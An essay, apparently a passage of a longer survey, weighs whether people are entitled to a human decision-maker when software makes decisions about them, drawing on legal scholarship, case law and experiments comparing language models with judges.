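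However, it can be hard to say which decision is better. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2024) accept that people often decide badly but reject the inference that machines decide better, which they call the "Awful Human Argument". Whether someone committed a crime has a correct answer, but how long she should spend in prison depends on what punishment is for. Even predictions can be impossible to check. If a court jails a man because software predicts that he will reoffend, it will never find out whether he would have done so if released. Solove and Matsumi also see some merit in human inconsistency, since a prejudice that varies from one official to the next may do less harm than one that a system applies to everybody.

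Huq and Coglianese both make exceptions for decisions about values, so part of this criticism does not apply to their arguments. But ordinary decisions often involve both prediction and values. Software can estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend, but someone still has to choose how much risk justifies keeping him in jail.

Coglianese also expects public opinion to change so much that people may demand a right to a machine's decision. He mentions eBay's automated system for settling disputes between buyers and sellers. Customers who have used it are apparently more likely to return to the site than customers who never had a dispute. His earlier paper with Hefter, *From Negative to Positive Algorithm Rights* (2022), traces how DNA analysis, breathalysers and radar speed detectors met resistance at first but later became tools that people could demand the state use. The comparison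 is limited because these tools provide evidence, such as the alcohol level in a driver's breath, and leave the verdict to a court, so a defendant can consistently demand both a DNA test and a human jury.

Many people still prefer human decision-makers, even though algorithms generally do better. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) examines this pattern. Huq would say that such a preference is not enough to create a right, and by the same reasoning, neither would a future preference for machines be.

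### What existing law can show

Several of Huq's replies depend on current American legal practice, which he treats as a rough guide to how much weight a value carries. If the law ignores an interest and nobody seriously objects, he takes that as some reason to doubt that the interest could support a new right. He admits, however, that the courts' due process decisions might be wrong.

The same legal facts can support opposite conclusions. The US Supreme Court has never held that a prisoner has a constitutional claim just because she is innocent. Huq cites this to show that American law entitles people to a reliable process rather than a correct result. Someone who thinks human rights exist regardless of national law might instead conclude that American law is defective.

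Legal practice also varies. Shany (2023) draws on the practice of international human rights law to argue for the right. Legal practice cannot settle whether that conclusion is correct, because the disagreement is partly about which practices should continue.

The legal scholar T. R. S. Allan connects the law's moral claim to people's allegiance with their taking part in its procedures as responsible and equal citizens. Huq concedes in a footnote that if this is a claim about what makes a state legitimate, it is one ground for the right that his examples from current law probably can't refute. He has no full theory of legitimacy to set against it and says only that he does not find it compelling.

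### Grounds that fail one at a time

Huq considers each ground for the right separately and asks whether it is enough, while Shany relies on several values at once. Weak reasons can add up, as when a doctor diagnoses an illness from symptoms that would each prove little alone, but each reason must provide at least some support. If Huq is correct that machines are more accurate, accuracy counts against a right to a human decision. He also thinks human minds are about as opaque as algorithms, and if so, opacity doesn't support either side.

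Other grounds for the right still carry some weight. Huq accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that a state needs sound reasons when it takes something important from a person. He also allows that the wider social effects might give a right "collateral support". A prison sentence raises nearly all of these considerations, while an application for a parking permit raises hardly any, so together they might justify a right to a human decision in a limited class of serious cases. Huq's conclusion leaves some room for this, because he denies only that there is a general justification. However, he would treat the wider effects as a matter of designing institutions well, not of individual rights.

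### Technical limits that have moved

Huq still thought the state should not use machines to make decisions where it lacked enough past data, where it had nothing measurable to predict, or where the decision involved ethical judgment. He based these limits on what the technology could do, and he saw no reason to think machine learning could handle ethical questions in the foreseeable future.

Coglianese notes that in 2023 a version of ChatGPT scored in the 90th percentile on the uniform bar exam, which many American states use to license lawyers. Language models can read a claimant's letter, consider an argument that nobody anticipated and write out reasons for a conclusion, which the prediction tools Huq studied could not do. Solove and Matsumi still quoted his ethical limit with approval in 2024, and added that algorithms do not feel emotions. Good moral judgment may require emotion, but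 machines can now produce answers to ethical questions, so a limit that rested on their inability to do so needs another justification.

Huq's argument would permit much more than it did in 2020 if software could make sentencing decisions as thoughtfully as a good judge. Anyone who still objected to letting such software send people to prison would have a moral objection rather than a technical one, and would need a ground of the kind that Huq rejected. Someone who accepts all his replies should be willing to let the software pass sentence.

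One of his limits has changed less. A bank can compare predicted defaults with actual ones, but nobody has a list of correct prison sentences against which to test a sentencing system. A right to a well-calibrated decision therefore offers little guidance in sentencing. Human judges have no such list either, so the lack of one does not show that they would sentence better. Without one, somebody has to choose between competing views of punishment, and a more capable machine would not settle who should choose.

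## The case for protecting the same interests with other rights

Some legal scholars agree that automated decisions threaten important interests but doubt that having a human decision-maker protects them. In *The Right to a Human Decision* (2026), Jeremias Adams-Prassl, a law professor at Oxford, examines the reasons people give for the right, from accuracy to dignity, and concludes that the right "has failed on all counts". He proposes that the law instead protect "human agency" by letting people help shape the systems that make decisions about them and challenge the results.

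### Humans before, after and above the loop

In *Should we ban automated decisions?*, Adams-Prassl (2025) attributes the problems with Article 22 of the GDPR to a misreading of the research on "human in the loop" systems, which need a person's input before they can act. He argues that this research does not support a general ban on full automation, even as a means to the EU's own aims, and that adding a person can make matters worse. He cites the "MABA-MABA trap", the assumption that a human and a machine together will have the strengths of both. The legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price named the trap after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at".

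He also objects to having one rule for fields as different as consumer credit, healthcare and employment. He expects any such rule to be too vague to apply consistently, too detailed to suit every field, or both. Regulators and courts in different EU countries already contradict each other about when a decision is "solely" automated, and he thinks the SCHUFA ruling added to the confusion. This objection is stronger against Article 22 than against a human right. The right to a fair trial covers both murder charges and boundary disputes. Statutes and courts have to work out what it requires in each, and few people think that makes the right worthless.

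Adams-Prassl would replace the general ban with a few targeted ones and add safeguards at other stages. He and four colleagues had already proposed a version for the workplace in *Regulating algorithmic management* (2023), which would ban full automation only for dismissals. Dismissal does unusual harm, and employment law already has to identify when it happens, so it is clear at what point a human must be involved. Managers could think properly about a few dismissals, but they would probably rubber-stamp the software's recommendations if they had to approve every one.

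The EU passed a similar rule in 2024, the Platform Work Directive, which requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close the account of someone who finds work through an app. Some American states have also chosen targeted rules. According to the consumer column *Every customer should have the right to reach a human*, a Georgia law lets health insurers use AI to speed up approvals of treatment, but from 2027 a human must review every refusal.

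For all other decisions that software makes or supports, Adams-Prassl and his colleagues rely on people "after the loop". Suppose an employer formally warns a warehouse worker because software gave her a low productivity score. She could demand written reasons, discuss the facts with someone competent and authorised to do so, and have a human review the warning. If the score rested on wrong data, the employer would have to correct the data and recalculate the score. If the software couldn't measure productivity properly, the employer would have to withdraw the warning. Because these rights also cover decisions that software only supports, nobody has to argue about whether a decision was "solely" automated.

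At the "before the loop" stage, employers would have to consult workers' representatives about new systems. Most employers buy their software but choose which features to switch on, so representatives could object to a monitoring tool before anyone used it. At the "above the loop" stage, employers would publish yearly assessments of how their systems affect pay, hours and safety. These stages can reveal problems that no individual would notice. A job applicant who never gets an interview can't tell whether the software also rejected everyone else from her neighbourhood, but a representative with access to all the results might be able to.

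The scheme would be harder to apply to lending, because borrowers have no union to represent them. Affected groups could instead have their own rights to contest AI systems, as *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* suggests. Someone would still have to decide who represents people whose only connection is that the same software rejected their loan applications.

### The right to contest

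In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue that Americans should have an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process and covering private companies as well as the state. They want this right in addition to regulation of whole systems, so they reject Huq's view that system-wide oversight can largely replace individual challenges.

The GDPR already lists a right to contest a decision alongside the right to human intervention, and Sarra (2020), in *Put Dialectics into the Machine*, argues that the right to contest cannot be reduced to the right to human intervention. A bank that refuses an application could provide human intervention by having a clerk look at the file again. To contest the refusal, the applicant needs to be able to argue that it was wrong and get an answer.

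The value of the right depends on how a legislature designs it. Kaminski and Urban compare existing schemes, including those for disputed credit card charges and for material removed from websites over copyright, on two criteria. The first is how much detail the law sets in advance. A "contestation rule" specifies details such as the notice a company must give and the deadline for its reply, while a "contestation standard" establishes only that people may contest a decision and leaves the details to others, possibly the company itself. The second is whether a scheme gives people grounds for a challenge or only a procedure. An applicant with a procedure but no grounds may get a hearing and then the same answer, because the law doesn't define what would make the refusal wrong. Article 22 of the GDPR leaves most of these design choices open.

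Proposals differ on what a person should be able to challenge. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, studied responses to an Australian discussion paper on AI ethics, which proposed letting people challenge the "use or output" of an algorithm. Some respondents wanted to add the algorithm's training data, its decision rules, its effects on groups and any human's role. Several pointed out that an individual would struggle to challenge the design of a system too complex or opaque for her to understand. Others wanted lawyers or other groups to be able to act for her.

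Respondents also disagreed about who should hear the challenge. Those who favoured external review often wanted a body independent of the decision-maker. The GDPR does not require this, so the human who intervenes can be one of the lender's own staff.

Contesting a decision does not, by definition, require a human reviewer. *Fair and Responsible AI* (2021) describes people contesting a decision through the AI system's own interface, though it warns that the "lack of human touch" could make this seem less fair. According to *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025), Kaminski and Urban's recommendations include notice, an explanation, a way to correct mistakes and an opportunity for human review.

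Access to evidence may matter more than whether the reviewer is human. Stewart (2026) describes a person who learns that her risk score was 0.73. She knows why she was refused, but she can't check the score, test what would have changed it or produce evidence against it. In an analysis of 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions, Stewart found that challengers without access to the evidence almost never won. Courts may order disclosure more readily when a case already looks strong, so lack of access probably doesn't fully explain why these challengers lost. Still, a human reviewer who could see only the score would be little better able to assess it than the applicant.

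The United Kingdom has tried something close to this approach. According to *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets software make most kinds of significant decision by default, provided that people can get information, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. But these safeguards apply only when there is "no meaningful human involvement" in a decision, and the right to information about the system's logic now has the same limit. A lender can therefore avoid all of these requirements by adding enough human involvement, and critics fear that this will encourage token reviews. The applicant may then learn very little, because British consumers generally have no right to reasons when a lender turns them down (Sargeant, *Mind the Gap*, 2026).

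Huq's worry about appeals also applies to the right to contest, because people whom the system correctly refused can contest the result too, and sometimes win. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?* therefore recommends a "systemic right of appeal", which would require a review of how a system's errors affect different groups and require its designers to justify their choices. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, found that people who contest decisions want help understanding them, support during the process and clarity about who is responsible. People without this help may not contest decisions at all.

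### The right to be an exception

A right that only works for people who complain leaves out many people who need it. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, by the computer scientists Sarah Cen and Manish Raghavan, puts the first duty on the decision-maker instead. In their account, the care a lender must take before trusting its software's assessment of an applicant depends on individualisation, uncertainty and harm.

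In a hypothetical example, a nurse comes home after eight years abroad and applies for a loan. The lender's software estimates that she has a 15 percent chance of defaulting, and the lender refuses anyone above 10 percent. Her file is accurate but nearly empty, because the software has no access to records of the mortgage she repaid abroad.

Individualisation concerns how much of the relevant information about the nurse the rule takes into account, and here it takes in too little. More detail doesn't always help, though, because the more precisely the lender describes her, the fewer past borrowers resemble her. Suppose its records contain only 40 people with a similar gap, of whom six, or 15 percent, defaulted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 7 to 29 percent, a range that includes the lender's limit of 10 percent.

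Some of this uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that it comes from missing knowledge. The lender could reduce it by asking for her foreign credit record. The rest, such as whether she will fall ill next year, is aleatoric, meaning that no information available today would remove it.

The greater the possible harm, the less uncertainty is acceptable. The lender might fairly refuse the nurse on the score alone if she wants the money for a holiday, but it would have to look for the missing record first if she needs the money to keep her home.

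If the lender refuses her without doing so, she can challenge it in three steps, which Cen and Raghavan adapt from American employment discrimination law. First, she shows that the lender did not give proper weight to harm, individualisation or uncertainty. The lender can then answer that doing better would have cost too much or harmed others disproportionately. She can still win by showing a workable alternative, such as accepting a certified statement from her foreign bank.

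A rejected loan applicant doesn't have to prove that she would have repaid the loan, because nobody can find that out once the lender has refused it. A lender that decided by tossing a coin would violate her right even if the decision happened to be correct.

In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the use of a risk score calculated by a secret method in sentencing Eric Loomis, partly because he could have denied or explained the information that went into it. Cen and Raghavan object that this left Loomis to find the system's faults. The right they propose would shift much of the burden of proof to those who relied on the score, who would have to show that it suited his case.

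The right gives less clear guidance when both outcomes can cause harm. The nurse, for example, could lose the home she was trying to save if she gets a loan she can't repay. Cen and Raghavan say that a decision-maker with too little certainty should choose the less harmful option, but they leave it to others to say how to measure harm.

### What the nurse would get

| Protection | Before the refusal | After the refusal | Does it require a human? |
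|---|---|---|---|
| Humans before, after and above the loop, extended to lending | Consultation about the scoring system and yearly checks on its effects | Reasons, a discussion, a review and correction | Yes, for the discussion and the review |
| Right to contest | Nothing specific to her | Notice, reasons and a challenge, on whatever grounds the law allows | Depends on the scheme |
| Right to be an exception | A check, in proportion to the harm, that the score fits her | A challenge to the care the lender took | No |
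| Right to a human decision, in Shany's form | Notice that AI is involved | An appeal to a human, if software decided alone | Yes |

The right to contest would not help the nurse if it let her dispute only the accuracy of her data, because her data are accurate. A right to a well-calibrated decision, Huq's alternative, would probably not help her either, since the software predicted a 15 percent risk of default and 15 percent of similar borrowers defaulted. Shany's right would give her a person with the power to change the result, but that person might look at the same thin file and agree with the software. The right to be an exception deals most directly with what went wrong, and it could help her even if she never complained.

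### Whether these rights still need a human

A defender of the right to a human decision can reply that most of these alternatives still involve a human. Adams-Prassl and his colleagues call their after-the-loop proposal a "right to human review". Shany's right already allows software to decide alone if the person can appeal to a human, so a right to contest before a human reviewer would satisfy much of it. On this view, the alternatives are mostly better versions of the right they were meant to replace. The reply is weaker against *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, under which the decision-maker may be a machine. Even under that proposal, though, someone has to judge whether the lender took enough care.

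Whether a human is needed depends on what the human is for. The CJEU gave a practical reason in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), a case about security services that scan phone and internet records automatically. It required a non-automated check before the authorities act against anyone, because such analysis always involves "some margin of error". Cen and Raghavan give another practical reason, that most data-driven rules have fixed inputs, while a judge can consider something unexpected. An ordinary credit score still has fixed inputs, but a language model can read a foreign mortgage statement even if nobody planned for it.

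Suppose her appeal goes to an AI system run by an independent ombudsman. It can inspect the lender's model, read her documents, give reasons and order the lender to reconsider. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) proposes a practical test for contestation. People must be able to find out how to challenge a decision and have an impartial person or system review it quickly. The reasons and any remedy they get must also be consistent with the terms announced to the public. The ombudsman's system could pass this test. It might also make the same mistakes as the lender's model if both had learned from similar data. That is a good reason to want a human reviewer for now, but it would no longer apply if engineers solved the problem.

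If the nurse still objected after a sound and independent review, her objection would be a moral one. She might say that only people should decide how much risk a lender must bear for her sake, or which harms are disproportionate, because these are choices about how people treat one another. That is a serious argument for having humans write the rules and sit on the highest courts. But it doesn't justify requiring a human decision in her own case, since a legislature could settle those questions for thousands of borrowers at once. A defender of the right would have to show that she is entitled to a human listener even when people have set the terms and the software applies them correctly.

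## Whether a fair hearing needs a human decision-maker

If people already have a right to a human decision, it most likely comes from the right to a fair hearing. Article 14 of the ICCPR entitles everyone to a fair and public hearing before a "competent, independent and impartial tribunal" when they face a criminal charge or when their rights and obligations are at stake in a "suit at law". In General Comment 32 (2007), the UN Human Rights Committee interpreted "suit at law" to include some disputes with public authorities, such as those over social security benefits. A bank's refusal of a loan falls outside the article unless the applicant goes to court.

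Neither text says that a tribunal must consist of human beings. The committee defines a tribunal mainly by its basis in law and its independence from the government and the legislature. It also tells judges not to let personal bias influence them and so assumes that judges are people, but nobody drafting the covenant in the 1960s had much reason to consider other kinds of judges. The committee requires a tribunal at only one stage of a case. So even if a tribunal has to be human, a ministry could let software refuse a benefit as long as the claimant could then go to court.

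Since the wording doesn't settle the matter, much depends on what hearings are for.

### Accuracy and respect

One theory is that hearings matter because they prevent mistakes. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), which concerned a man who had lost his disability benefits, the US Supreme Court said that when someone asks for more procedure, judges should weigh how much the person stands to lose, how far the extra procedure would reduce the risk of a mistake, and what it would cost the government. This reasoning resembles a cost-benefit calculation, though the Court gave no formula. Suppose that wrongly losing a benefit costs a claimant $10,000, and that a hearing would cut the chance of this from 6 percent to 4 percent. The hearing is worth $200 per case, and due process would require it only if it cost less than that. If software could achieve the same reduction for $5, this theory would offer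 no reason to insist on a person.

The American administrative lawyer Jerry Mashaw complained that the Court treated accuracy as the only purpose of procedure. He then looked for a theory based on dignity. According to Huq, Mashaw thought that people need to explain and justify their actions, and that denying them the opportunity denies their self-worth. A hearing can therefore matter even to a claimant who was always going to lose.

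Huq doubts that the law protects participation for its own sake. The best example he finds of such protection is the American right of criminal defendants to represent themselves, even when a lawyer would do better. But most defendants speak through lawyers, and courts hold the rest to strict formal rules, so Huq thinks the law really protects the choice of who speaks. This shows that people can be heard without speaking in person, but neither this point nor Mashaw's theory settles whether the listener must be human.

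### What Taylor knew

The case of Catherine Taylor, the housing applicant whom a background check wrongly flagged, suggests a common-sense argument for a human listener. The argument goes that she needed a person because she knew the record was mistaken and had no way to tell the software, while a person could have found out.

Software that cannot take in what people know about their own cases is a real and widespread problem. The American law professor Frank Pasquale gives two examples in *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021). Michigan's automated system for policing unemployment benefits charged more than 40,000 people and billed them about five times what they had received, and 93 percent of the charges were wrong. Australia's "Robodebt" system reclaimed benefits on the basis of flawed data and mistaken assumptions about the law. Many of the people affected probably had a payslip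 or a letter that would have settled the matter.

Taylor needed a way to get a correction into the system, but it is less certain that she needed a person. The housing authority could have shown her the record, asked whether it was hers, and had software compare the dates of birth and addresses. In *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), the US Supreme Court required that pupils suspended from school for up to ten days be given notice of the accusation, an explanation of the evidence and a chance to answer it. Pasquale found no final court that had decided whether a human must provide these things.

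Huq replies instead that the law often fixes in advance which facts count. If a rule denies a benefit to anyone above a certain income, even a human official could not act on a claimant's unusual reasons for needing the money. Even a vague standard such as "dangerousness" tends to become a set of narrower rules once officials have applied it thousands of times. Hearing more from the person would then rarely add anything.

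This is a good answer to someone who wants an exception, but Taylor didn't want one. She disputed a fact that the rule made decisive, and even a closed rule has to be applied to the right person. Huq accepts that flawed records cause such mistakes, and he notes that agencies may have a financial incentive to leave their records uncorrected, which is a reason not to rely on them to find the mistakes unprompted.

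It also matters who decides what a vague rule means. Citron (2008), in *Technological Due Process*, observed that automated systems combine two activities that American law keeps apart: making general rules, which the public can comment on, and deciding individual cases, in which the person affected can be heard. Suppose a statute bars applicants with "a relevant criminal history" and a programmer codes this as "any criminal record under a matching name", which is a new and worse rule. Applicants lose both protections if the public was not consulted about the new rule and they cannot challenge it in their own cases.

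### Decisions without reasons

People who value hearings as a form of respect usually want reasons too, because reasons show a person that somebody considered her argument. Huq points out that the state often acts without giving any. A trial judge may overrule an objection in one word, and the US Supreme Court refuses most appeals without explanation. If every official act needed full reasons, government could not function.

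Most of his examples differ importantly from Taylor's case. An overruled objection is one step in a trial that ends in a judgment, and when the Supreme Court refuses an appeal, a lower court's decision remains in place. But a public body that takes something valuable from a particular person usually has to explain why. General Comment 32, for example, calls for courts to make their essential findings, evidence and legal reasoning public even when they have excluded the public from the trial.

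Huq's comparison between software and human minds is more persuasive. He notes that science has no accepted theory of how the brain produces a decision, and that people often can't explain their own. We cope with this by questioning them afterwards. Engineers can do something similar with software by making it keep records that nobody can secretly alter. They can also run it again with one fact changed to see whether the result changes, which isn't possible with a judge. If Taylor's lawyer had been able to rerun the background check without the disputed record, she could have shown exactly how that record affected her client.

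But a lawyer can do this only with access to the system, and keeping a human in charge of the decision does not guarantee that access.

### The risk score in *State v. Loomis*

The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the use of a secret risk score in sentencing Eric Loomis, who had pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting. The trial judge had ruled out probation partly because Loomis scored high on COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending. But the court held that, under due process, such a score may not be "the determinative factor" in deciding whether an offender can safely live in the community under supervision. Huq takes this to mean that a human judge must remain involved in the decision.

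American due process law already contains something like a right to a human decision, at least in Wisconsin. That right helped Loomis less than one might expect, because although a judge sentenced him, neither of them could see how COMPAS had weighed the information about him. Loomis also never had a proceeding that fully explored the algorithm and its data. Coglianese and Lehr, whom Pasquale quotes, are generally optimistic about automation in government, but they concede that such a proceeding is probably the only meaningful way to find errors in a system like this.

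On the accuracy theory, Loomis would have been better off with less human discretion and more access to the software. The respect theory may not support the court's approach either, because he could not challenge how the tool had used the information about him.

### Tasioulas on decisions that merely match the law

The legal philosopher John Tasioulas thinks that something would be missing even if a machine always reached the legally correct result. In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, he considers what would happen if AI replaced appeal court judges. He assesses the idea by the rule of law, the value that seems most favourable to it. He understands the rule of law narrowly, as a set of formal demands, such as that laws should be public, clear and stable, and that officials should apply the law they have announced.

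Human judges often fail to apply the law consistently. Tasioulas cites a study of American asylum cases assigned to judges at random. One judge admitted 5 percent of applicants and another 88 percent. Someone who lost before the first judge could reasonably doubt that the law had decided her case.

Some legal scholars conclude that only results should count. Eugene Volokh would accept an AI judge if its written judgments persuaded a panel of expert lawyers as well as human judgments do. Tasioulas replies that this overlooks why officials should follow the law. In his view, the rule of law respects people's "rational autonomy", their ability to weigh reasons and act on them. A person plans her life around the law and is entitled to a decision that someone reached because of that law, rather than one that merely matches it.

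He puts four questions to any explanation that an AI system offers:

- Is an explanation available at all, given trade secrets and the complexity of the system?
- Can an ordinary person understand it?
- Does it justify the decision, or only describe what produced it?
- Did the justification actually bring the decision about?

Tasioulas illustrates the third question with an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies by looking for snow. Its answers were mostly right and its method was easy to explain, but snow is no reason to call an animal a wolf. Similarly, software might learn that claims from a certain law firm usually fail, and no claimant should have to accept that as a reason for losing. On the fourth question, he compares a justification added afterwards, whether by a person or another program, to "fool's gold".

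Even a system that passed all four tests would lack what Tasioulas calls answerability. A human judge commits herself to the law and takes responsibility for each decision. The people who build and adopt an AI system are responsible too, but more diffusely, to everyone it affects and for decisions they often did not foresee. Tasioulas thinks litigants can value having a judge who answers to them even when they are sure the judge was wrong. He also values what he calls reciprocity, in which the judge and the litigant are both trying to follow the same law and can reason about it together at trial.

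One objection is that many human judges also write up their reasons after deciding, and few answer to anyone in a way that a losing party would notice. Tasioulas accepts that he is describing an ideal, but replies that a human judge could live up to it, so it makes sense to hope for this from a judge but not from a machine. This reply has some force for an appeal court that can spend days on a case, but much less for a benefits office where an official has a few minutes for each file.

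Tasioulas also concedes that his argument doesn't settle whether to use AI judges. Greater consistency and lower costs could outweigh what people would lose, and he expects the answer to vary by area of law. So the chapter gives a reason to prefer human judges but doesn't establish a right to them.

Schmidt Sciences' interview *Community Perspective* includes the right to a human decision among the new human rights that AI calls for. This is a right to have a person make the initial decision, so it is stricter than Shany's version, under which an appeal to a person can be enough. The interview compares it to trial by jury, which people support even if experts would reach better verdicts. The comparison shows that people can reasonably value a process apart from its results. But many countries hold fair trials without juries, and the ICCPR doesn't require juries, so a process can be valuable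 without being a human right.

### Pasquale's core of due process

Pasquale argues that people are entitled to four core features of due process in all but the most trivial or routine disputes with the state: a chance to explain their case, a judgment by a human being, an explanation of that judgment and an appeal.

The requirement of human judgment is the controversial one, and he gives several arguments for it. The first is that every precedent on due process involved people facing other people, so the requirement was there all along. This proves little, because the judges in those cases had no alternative to consider, and hearings may be able to do without a feature that all past hearings shared.

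His second argument comes from the legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, who think that judgment in a democracy should be "role-reversible", meaning that those who judge should be liable to be judged in the same way. A judge who could herself go to prison has reason to take a prison sentence seriously, and a machine does not. They think role-reversibility matters even if it makes decisions no more accurate. The argument fits a criminal trial best, since anyone might one day face a criminal charge. It fits less well when an immigration judge is a citizen, who will never face deportation, or when a salaried official who may never need housing aid decides who gets it.

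Pasquale also thinks that people must take responsibility for the legal system's critical decisions and should not merely collect information for a machine. This view is close to Tasioulas's idea of answerability. In support, Pasquale cites *Morgan v. United States*, an American case from the 1930s, for the principle that whoever hears a case must also decide it.

Pasquale's main fear is that people will sign these protections away. He imagines a state that offers disability claimants an extra $20 a month if they let it monitor their social media accounts. A machine learning program would stop the benefits of anyone it classified as fit for work, with no appeal. Pasquale wants courts to reject such deals, partly because someone who needs money now may not think through a loss that could come later. Once most claimants had accepted, officials might also suspect those who refused of having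 something to hide, so the choice would no longer be free.

These are good reasons not to let the state buy people out of their procedural rights. But they apply equally to all four features, so they can't show that a human judgment belongs among them.

### Machines that read arguments and write reasons

Unlike Taylor's background check, a language model could have read a letter from her and answered each of her points. This removes the practical obstacle that her argument for a human decision-maker depended on, and makes Tasioulas's worry about fool's gold more pressing.

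*Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?* (Pasquale, 2025) draws on press reports to describe Nevada's plan to use AI in unemployment appeals. After each hearing, a Google AI service analyses the transcript and documents, then recommends approving, denying or modifying the claim. A human referee reviews the recommendation and either signs the ruling or revises it. If the referee revises it, the department investigates the discrepancy. Officials hoped to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes.

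A human referee still formally decides the case, but if she spends only five minutes on it, she cannot read a long transcript and would be relying on the AI system's account of what the claimant said. Her mistakes could also be hard to undo, because a Nevada court hearing a further appeal cannot substitute its own judgment for hers. If the system misread the claimant's evidence and the referee didn't notice, the error might never be corrected.

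Pasquale thinks the plan would be troubling even without such mistakes. He rejects the comparison between the AI system and a clerk who drafts rulings for a judge. He says a clerk reasons about a world she has some experience of, while generative AI is "merely a next-token predictor". That phrase describes how a model produces text, but not whether the text answers the claimant's argument, which a reader could check.

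He has a better argument from Australian law. In *Tickner v Chapman*, a government minister had to consider people's submissions about land that First Nations women regarded as sacred, where developers wanted to build, but he relied on a summary. The judges held that he had to know what the submissions said and form his own view of them, because someone who reads a summary considers "someone else's view". A Nevada referee who read only the AI system's recommendation would fail this test, as would one who read only a human clerk's memo. The decision-maker must therefore think about the case, and not every human one does.

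Courts differ on how much thought a decision-maker must give a case. In a later Australian case, a judge held that 43 minutes was not enough for a minister to engage with two cases totalling more than 700 pages. In *Albathani v. INS* (2003), an American appeals court accepted a procedure under which a member of the immigration appeals board had decided more than fifty cases in a day, at about ten minutes each. It is hard to say how much of a hearing the people who lost those appeals received, even though a human decided them.

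Judges have also begun to use AI. Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026) describes a survey sent to 502 American federal judges in December 2025, which 112 answered. About 62 percent of respondents used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, according to Practice Source's *Lawsites Report*, though only 5 percent did so daily. Judges who like AI may have been more willing to respond. Still, future choices may often be between different mixtures of human and machine work.

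### Experiments on AI judges

Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and the researcher Shivam Saran have tested how well language models judge by giving them the same cases that earlier researchers had given to real judges.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4o decide a war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had also decided. The case had four versions, which varied whether the precedent supported conviction or acquittal and whether the defendant was a remorseful man who now worked for reconciliation or an unrepentant one who mocked the court. Only the precedent was legally relevant. The judges tended to discount it and to favour the sympathetic defendant. GPT-4o followed the precedent however sympathetic the defendant was, much as law students had done.

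Judges rarely handle war crimes, so the next experiment used a car accident. A woman is severely injured while a friend is driving, and the court must decide which state's law applies. Under Nebraska law she would receive $750,000 for pain, disfigurement and similar harms, while Kansas law caps the amount at $250,000. In half the versions the case is in Wyoming, where a firm rule selects the law of the state where the accident happened. In the other half it is in South Dakota, which applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The researchers took this to be the state where both people lived. As before, the versions also varied which party was more sympathetic.

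The 61 federal judges who took part had 50 minutes each and chose the legally correct state 52 percent of the time. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) ran GPT-5 on the same materials 200 times, 25 for each of the eight versions, and it was correct every time, as was Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Older models ranged from 92 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 50 percent for GPT-4.1, which always got South Dakota's standard right and Wyoming's rule wrong.

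The judges seem to have disliked the cap, so their errors don't show that they were merely guessing. The law called for the cap in 46 percent of their cases, but 31 percent of them applied it, and they avoided it more often under South Dakota's looser standard. Posner and Saran suggest that the judges may have wanted to do justice to a badly injured woman, and that South Dakota law may have given them room to do so. Some of their "errors" might then be legitimate judgments. The judges also worked without clerks or colleagues, on a single legal question. Running one model 200 times is also closer to asking one judge the same question repeatedly than to surveying 200 judges.

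The written opinions bear on Tasioulas's argument. Posner and Saran found GPT-5's opinions clear, accurate and well written in every case. Most opinions, by both judges and GPT-5, did not mention how the cap would limit what the woman received. If the cap influenced the judges, as the numbers suggest, then some of them left out some or all of their real reasons. The experiment cannot show that GPT-5's stated reasons caused its rulings either. But its rulings changed when the legally relevant facts changed and stayed the same when only the sympathetic party changed, as one would expect if the law determined its rulings.

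Consistency of this kind is fairly new. Posner and Saran cite a study by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, who repeatedly asked earlier models which side should win a series of invented legal disputes. Some models gave inconsistent answers to as many as half of the questions, so a litigant who lost before one of them could reasonably ask for a second decision.

Posner and Saran (2025) concluded in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* that AI should support human judgment and not try to replicate all of it.

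An accurate ruling may still seem unfair to the person who receives it. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) asked members of the American public to rate the fairness of legal proceedings before human and AI judges. Participants rated the human proceedings as fairer, but the gap shrank when the AI judge held a hearing and when its decisions were easier to interpret. A human proceeding without these features could seem no fairer than an AI proceeding with them. The preference for humans seemed to come more from beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness than from doubts about whether the judge had understood the litigant's perspective.

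This suggests that many people want a human judge for reasons that a good enough machine could satisfy, which counts against Tasioulas's view. It doesn't refute him, because people can be wrong about what they are owed, and they may judge an imaginary hearing differently from a real one they have lost.

### What it means to be heard

The disagreement is about what "being heard" requires. One view is that a person has been heard if different facts or a stronger argument could have changed the decision. Researchers can test this by changing the argument and checking whether the decision changes, as Posner and Saran in effect did with GPT-5. Taylor's background check would have failed the test, because nothing she said could have affected it. A referee who signs whatever appears on the screen would also fail. A language model that took every relevant point into account would pass, and on this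 view the hearing would not be unfair just because the model isn't human.

The other answer is that being heard requires someone who can be held to account to have understood the argument. Imagine a Nevada claimant who says she missed a shift because her employer changed the schedule without telling her. An AI system reads the whole transcript, finds no evidence of a change and rules against her for reasons nobody can fault. She has no complaint if being heard means having been able to change the result. But if it means that an answerable person has understood her, she has not yet had a hearing, and a referee who listened properly would give her one even if the ruling were the same.

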